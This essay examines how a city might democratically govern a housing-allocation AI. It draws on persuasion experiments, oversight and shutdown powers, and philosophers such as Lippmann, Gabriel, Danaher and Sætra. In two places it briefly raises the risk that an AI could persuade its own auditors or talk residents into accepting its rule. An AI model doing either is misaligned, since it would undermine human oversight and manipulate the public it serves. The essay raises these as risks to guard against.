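The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Among people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans.

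The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. Tailoring a message to its reader may matter less. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the evidence as conflicting and cites large experiments that found only small effects. A ban on personalised persuasion, like OpenAI's, could therefore leave much of this influence in place.

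In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. So a single conversation would probably matter little if it took place long before a vote, but it might matter a lot the day before. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations over several years would add up.

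The participants were paid volunteers who had fairly long chats with an AI that the researchers had told to persuade them. A housing assistant wouldn't have that instruction by default, but an office that liked its current rules would have a motive to add it. Governments already campaign for their policies, though they can't hold a private conversation with every voter. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the risk that an AI with the wrong objectives could persuade the people who audit it.

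Since audiences can't reliably spot false claims, the researchers think accuracy will depend on how companies train and instruct their models and on who oversees them. Labels seem insufficient, because studies have not found that telling people an AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive. Shorter and slower answers might help, but would also give residents less information. The housing city could have its election authority write the assistant's answers about anything on the ballot, and let supporters and opponents check them.

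The city could also measure the assistant's influence by giving a randomly chosen group of residents a printed leaflet instead of access to the assistant, then comparing their opinions with those of the assistant's users before the vote. A difference wouldn't prove manipulation, since the assistant might have explained the issue better. But if the difference was larger than the winning margin, the city would have good reason to examine what the assistant told people and perhaps to hold the vote again.

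### Stopping, changing or replacing the AI

If the auditor finds that the AI is ignoring the ten-year limit, somebody must have the power to stop it. US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring each high-impact use of AI up to minimum safeguards, including testing, monitoring and a way to appeal, or "safely discontinue" it. The Department of Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, published its updated list in July, FedScoop reports. A policy analyst asked what had happened since April with the uses for which the department had not previously described any safeguards. A duty to stop is weak if the agency that benefits from the system also decides whether the system complies.

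The housing city could divide the powers like this:

| Power | Who could hold it | When they could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the AI | The auditor or a court | At once, if there is evidence of serious harm; the council would have to confirm the auditor's decision within two weeks |
| Change its objective | Residents and the council | At the regular vote, or earlier if a rule has effects that voters did not expect |
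| Replace it | The council | When faults keep returning or the contract ends |

The auditor should not be able to change the weights, because she would then be setting policy instead of checking it. Her power to suspend the AI also needs limits, because flats stand empty and families keep waiting during a suspension. She could suspend only the part that failed. If the AI misjudged medical letters, for example, officials could read those letters and leave the rest to the AI.

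This works only if officials can still do the job themselves. Amsterdam could drop its welfare model easily because its caseworkers had never stopped checking applications. After ten years with a housing AI, the city might have no officer who had ever ranked an applicant. Each year the AI performed well would make it harder to justify paying people to keep a skill they hardly used.

Alberta, in Canada, shows how quickly a government can come to rely on AI for work that people would struggle to take over. Its technology ministry says that agents built with Anthropic's Claude reviewed 466 million lines of government code in 20 hours, a job it estimates would have taken people more than six years. BetaKit's *Alberta is open-sourcing its AI playbook for government* adds that the US government had recently frozen all foreign access to Anthropic's latest models for a time. A foreign government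 may therefore be able to shut down a public service that the country's own citizens depend on too much to suspend.

The housing city could prepare by having its officers allocate one week's flats each year without the AI, using the simple formula and the paper files. The auditor could compare their decisions with those the AI would have made, which would also give her a fresh set of human judgements for testing. If the officers couldn't manage a week, the city would need to train more of them before it gave the AI more work.

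## Should the public's moral expectations bind a governing AI?

Suppose 70% of residents vote to give ten extra points to applicants born in the city. Under the first set of weights, the woman on dialysis has 26 points and the couple with three children has 21. If she was born abroad and the couple were born in the city, their score rises to 31 and they get the flat, and an auditor would find that the AI had done exactly what the residents voted for.

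Anyone who thinks the city should refuse to install this rule has to explain why the residents' vote is not final and who should be able to overrule it.

### What the public knows enough to decide

The American journalist Walter Lippmann thought the public should check the use of state power, with the help of experts and journalists who disagree publicly, but should not direct policy. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he argued that nobody can be fully informed about every question a government faces. As Rahwan explains, even an expert in medicine does not know enough to weigh in on monetary policy. Lippmann wrote that public opinion "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle".

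In the housing city, doctors and housing officers would then set the weights, and residents would vote only on whether to remove a council that misused the AI. This would prevent some harm. A resident who wrongly believes that dialysis patients can manage in any flat will give medical need too little weight, and sick applicants will suffer as a result.

Rahwan sees a lot of merit in Lippmann's argument, but replies that the public also shapes a society's moral values. Experts can influence those values by supplying facts, for example about the benefits of recycling, but they can't dictate them. The values must then influence the measures people use to judge experts and AI. A housing officer's expertise therefore could not determine the weights.

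The two roles are hard to separate in practice. The city could let doctors place each illness on the 0-to-10 scale and let residents decide what a point is worth. But whether severe depression is a 3 or a 6 is partly a value judgement, so residents should be able to see and challenge the scale too.

Rahwan's reply also leaves open whether the public's values are right, even if the public is the right body to ask about them. He says that norms come from social and evolutionary forces, and such forces once produced wide support for slavery.

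### When a majority wrongs a minority

Lippmann's worry about ignorance doesn't apply to the vote on birthplace, because residents may know that the woman on dialysis needs the flat more and still prefer to give it to locals. In the nineteenth century, Alexis de Tocqueville and John Stuart Mill warned of a "tyranny of the majority", in which the many use their votes to oppress the few.

Polis's group-aware consensus score gives minorities some protection, but only if the software detects them as a group. If foreign-born applicants made up 2% of the participants and were scattered across several opinion groups, they could not block anything.

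A stronger protection is to exclude some matters from public votes. Rahwan wants society to identify the rights that an AI must respect, but a majority that chooses those rights can leave out any it finds inconvenient. Constitutions therefore usually let judges enforce rights and make them harder to change than ordinary laws.

Courts already review whether housing rules are discriminatory. Hillingdon, a London borough, generally required applicants to have lived there for ten years before they could join the higher-priority bands of its waiting list. The same rule applied to everyone, but Irish Travellers and refugees were less likely to meet it. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that this was indirect discrimination and that the council had not justified it, so an AI that applied the rule correctly would still have discriminated unlawfully.

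*The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, is perhaps the best-known case against giving judges such power. Waldron pointed out that people sincerely disagree about rights. Judges, like legislators, settle their disagreements by majority vote, but far fewer people get a vote. He saw no good reason to prefer the judges' majority in a society that takes rights seriously and has a working legislature.

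But Waldron was writing about laws that elected representatives had debated and passed. His argument gives much less support to a single ballot on an AI's weights, where nobody has to hear from the people who would lose. A judge at least has to listen to the woman on dialysis and give reasons for the ruling.

### Who set the limits for Germany's driverless cars?

Germany has already had to decide what a machine must never do, whatever the public prefers. At the transport minister's request, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up 20 rules for self-driving cars. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable.

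Moral Machine visitors had favoured several such distinctions. Judging by later surveys that let people choose equal treatment, the public disagrees with the commission only about age, if at all.

The commission based its prohibition on constitutional law. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had struck down a power to shoot down hijacked passenger planes. The court reasoned that a state treats innocent people as mere instruments when it sacrifices them to save others. The commission admitted that this position is controversial in law and ethics, but wanted lawmakers to follow it.

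The commission was less strict about counting casualties. It said a car's software may aim to reduce their number if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. Before an accident, nobody knows whether the car will hit them, so everyone has a reason to want such software. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. But it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and the car can't save them all.

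The housing city could test proposed rules with the same reasoning. Anyone can fall ill, so extra points for medical need protect every resident. But someone born abroad can never gain from a birthplace bonus, so she has no such reason to accept it. The test is rough, because a childless man of 70 will probably never gain from the points for children in overcrowded homes either, yet those points hardly violate his rights.

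The commission had 14 members, only one of them a woman. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and the others included professors of law, philosophy and engineering, a Catholic bishop, the heads of a motorists' club and a consumer federation, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. None of the members were chosen by lot from the public. The report says that manufacturers face no special liability if they do everything reasonably expected of them to make their cars safe. That may be good law, but two of the members who endorsed it worked for car manufacturers.

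The commission could only recommend its rules, but in 2021 the German parliament used its report as the basis for a law on autonomous driving. The law forbids cars to put one life before another because of personal characteristics but does not explicitly forbid them to count lives, according to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*. Experts proposed the limit, elected politicians made it binding, and the constitutional court can review it. The housing city could copy this arrangement and have a court or legal officer check each option before the ballot, so that residents don't vote for a rule that a judge would later strike down.

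### Principles that people can accept as fair

Rights would exclude the birthplace bonus, but they leave most of the weights open. In a widely cited article, Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things that an AI could follow. The differences are easy to see in the housing city:

| What the AI follows | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Told to shorten the average wait, it houses the easiest cases first |
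| Intentions | It recognises that the council wanted hard cases to move faster too |
| Revealed preferences | It infers what residents want from their behaviour, such as which districts they avoid |
| Ideal preferences | It estimates what they would want if they were well informed and thought clearly |
| Interests | It does what is good for them, whether or not they want it |
| Values | It does what they, or their society, consider morally right |

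Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, wants to combine these through a set of principles. He thinks theorists should look for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite widely differing moral beliefs, and that they don't have to discover which moral principles are true first.

This can give a different result from adding up preferences. Suppose the city could house five people who have just left prison. Each would gain 100 units of satisfaction, while 1,000 neighbours who would rather not live near them would each lose one. An AI that maximised total satisfaction would refuse the five a home, since 1,000 is more than 500. With enough neighbours, it would refuse however desperate the five were. But the neighbours would struggle to defend the principle that someone can go homeless because many people mildly dislike living near him. They would probably reject it if they thought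 they might one day be in his position.

Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. One is to look for values that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights. Another is to use voting methods from social choice theory to combine people's views. A third is to ask, as Rawls did, what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position.

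Derek Leben has turned the veil of ignorance into a procedure for self-driving cars, which Rahwan describes. The car chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad, on the assumption that someone who didn't know whether she was the passenger or the pedestrian would want this. Take an invented example:

| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Pedestrian's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
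| Brake in a straight line | 90% | 20% |
| Swerve | 50% | 50% |

Leben's car would swerve, because the lowest chance of survival is then 50% instead of 20%. But Harsanyi argued that people behind the veil would maximise their average prospects. Someone equally likely to be either person has a 55% chance of surviving if the car brakes and 50% if it swerves, so a car that followed Harsanyi would brake. Philosophers still disagree about who is right, so an appeal to fairness can leave the AI without a clear instruction.

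Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, criticises the focus on preferences more broadly. He blames an "optimizing mindset" among computer scientists and economists for the idea that AI should satisfy as many human preferences as possible. He argues for an ethics that recognises many kinds of value and gives weight to procedures and participation as well as outcomes. On this view, an applicant is wronged if nobody hears her case, even if she would have lost anyway.

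In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people an AI affects should negotiate standards suited to its social role, and that the AI should follow them. We expect a housing officer to be impartial even if most residents want her to favour their friends, and we could expect the same of a housing AI.

These proposals still leave a choice for voters, because many different sets of weights could fit a fair principle such as "give priority to those in greatest need". The city could sensibly use rights and fair principles to decide which options go on the ballot, and then let the residents' choice bind the AI. A few residents will reject even principles that seem fair to everyone else, and the city would have to give them reasons without expecting to convince them.

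### Is more participation always better?

Even within those limits, the city might ask too much of its residents. *Against "Democratizing AI"* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. One of its five objections is that these calls rest on weak grounds because they don't answer a need for legitimation. That is plausible for an app that sorts holiday photos, which nobody needs a vote to authorise, but much less convincing for an AI that allocates public housing, because its decisions are acts of government.

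His other objections have more force here. Participation can duplicate existing institutions, and the housing city already has an elected council. Participation also takes resources, which leads to new injustices. For example, three weekends of discussion would exclude a tenant who works nights but not a retired homeowner. Himmelreich also thinks broad participation is morally short-sighted and the wrong response to the injustices that led people to demand it.

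He would rather improve the democratic quality of the officials and agencies that carry out collective decisions. For the housing AI, that could mean a council that debates the weights in public and an office required to answer questions about them. Those are good measures, but a council can neglect people who rarely vote. A small assembly drawn by lot could correct that at modest cost.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics in general by identifying eight arguments against democratising AI that look plausible but, in their view, rest on misconceptions. They also note that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means. Part of the dispute may therefore be about the definition, since many of the people Himmelreich criticises would count his stronger public agencies as democratisation.

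### When citizens can't follow the reasons

Residents could choose every rule and still not understand the decisions that follow. The philosopher Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do. Humans may still supervise it. He argues as follows:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
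2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and understanding.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He uses "legitimacy" to mean what gives a government the right to exercise power over people. He thinks good results aren't enough to give it that right, because if they were, a court could justify mistreating witnesses to get more accurate verdicts. He also doesn't think a respectful procedure can justify clearly bad results.

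Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses. Software assigns each item to any free space, so a book may lie next to a saucepan. This saves time and reduces waste, but workers can no longer find anything without the software's directions. They know why the system exists but can't follow what it does. Danaher fears that governments will adopt simple algorithms for good reasons and gradually end up in the same position.

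Danaher argues that citizens need to know more than what a system is for. People whom a tax algorithm selects for investigation, for example, should be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, although they need not know every technical detail. The housing formula meets this standard, but a language model that reads applicants' files might not, even if residents had voted for the principle it follows.

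He gives three reasons why governments would struggle to make such systems understandable. Companies and agencies keep them secret, machine learning produces rules that people can't easily interpret, and programmers build new algorithms on top of old ones. A city could prevent the secrecy through its contracts. The other two problems are harder to solve, but a city can avoid much of both by using a simple formula wherever one will do.

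Danaher doesn't want to abolish these systems, since they can catch tax evaders whom overworked officials miss. He also discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities by limiting officials' discretion. Zarsky suspects that some of the unease about algorithms comes from a privileged majority who could previously rely on officials to be biased in their favour. If so, a majority might vote against a housing AI because it was fair. Danaher doesn't endorse Zarsky's argument, because algorithms can copy human bias, as the first version of Amsterdam's welfare model did. He examines remedies from human review to merging humans with machines, and doubts that any would be enough by itself.

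*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* disputes Danaher's account of why opacity matters. It argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. For example, an applicant who can't learn why she was refused a flat can't show that the AI rejected her because of her birthplace. This seems right in many cases, and it makes the problem easier to manage, because strong appeals and audits could uncover such violations even if the AI's reasoning remained opaque. But a person who loses her home may reasonably want to know why, even if every audit shows that the AI respected her rights.

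### Judging an AI by its results

If an AI governed much better than people do, perhaps citizens should put up with not understanding it. Sætra (2020) develops this argument in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, concluding that AI should have the power to make policy in certain complex areas. The premises are that politics should first settle a society's fundamental values, by which people can judge policies; that governments should adopt the policies that are best by that standard; and that AI is better than humans at finding and carrying out such policies in these areas.

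Sætra doesn't claim that AI could already do this when he was writing. To set the technical doubts aside, he imagines a society that finds a "magical decision box". People give it goals and limits, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it does much better than human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons.

He then answers the main objections to using it. Citizens already leave most policy details to officials they don't understand, and politicians adopt tax plans whose economics they can't follow. If politics dealt only with basic values, more people might be able to take part. He argues that forbidding machines to make decisions affecting human wellbeing would rule out even a car's brake assistant. Either the manufacturer or a human council could answer for the AI's mistakes.

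Danaher replies to the comparison with officials by arguing that citizens shouldn't accept more decisions they can't follow just because they already can't follow some. Sætra answers that an AI only has to be better than the current system, not ideal.

The argument depends heavily on separating values from technical policy, but Sætra himself accepts that technical questions are political. If residents told the AI only to "house people fairly", it would have to choose the weights, and most of the moral disagreement is about those. If residents chose the weights themselves, the AI would do little more than arithmetic. The case for AI is much stronger for a problem like Boston's bus routes, where people agree on the aim and can easily measure success.

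A good record can also stop being a reliable guide. Sætra mentions that the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted machine-learning models trained on normal behaviour. He therefore requires human control, a backup and a democratic process for setting society's goals. Under these conditions, his AI would be bound by the public's values but free to choose the means. He adds that real AI systems, unlike the box, have makers who usually want to earn money.

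Sætra also co-wrote the 2022 article that criticised DeepMind's voting game. In a talk described by the University of Oslo, he argued that people who value human involvement in politics may need new and stronger defences of it. His thought experiment shows why they may need them, because someone who defends democracy only for producing good policies would have to give it up if the box produced better ones.

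### Would people accept it?

In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving their seats to an algorithm. In Europe, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, but 69% of British respondents were against the idea. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents supported it and 60% of Americans opposed it.

Two years earlier, only a quarter of Europeans in a survey by the same university had favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't show that support doubled. The later question mentioned getting rid of politicians, and some people may have said yes for that reason alone.

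People seem to object more to an AI governing alone than to one that shares decisions with politicians. In an experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020), 572 people judged decisions in the European Union made by politicians alone, by an AI alone, or by both together. Participants thought that politicians alone gave citizens the most say, but they rated the joint arrangement as highly as politicians alone for its procedure and its results. They tended to see an AI deciding alone as illegitimate.

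These results all predate ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed a lot since. The respondents were also judging something they had never experienced. Many parents in Boston might have supported an efficient school timetable in a survey and then protested when they saw the times for their own children.

High support wouldn't prove that rule by AI was legitimate either. Legitimacy is a government's right to rule, and people can accept an unjust government because they are used to it or don't know what it does. An AI that talks to them every day could also persuade them to accept its own rule. Sætra discusses the objection that people won't regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. A survey could prove that prediction wrong, but it couldn't refute Danaher's claim that citizens are entitled to take part and to understand.

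Acceptance still matters in practice, since people who reject a system may evade it or refuse to give it honest information. Acceptance is better evidence of consent if people have seen the system's decisions and can still refuse it. The housing city could therefore hold a vote on the AI itself every few years, as it might on residents' virtual voters. Even if 75% voted yes, the other 25% would keep their right to appeal.
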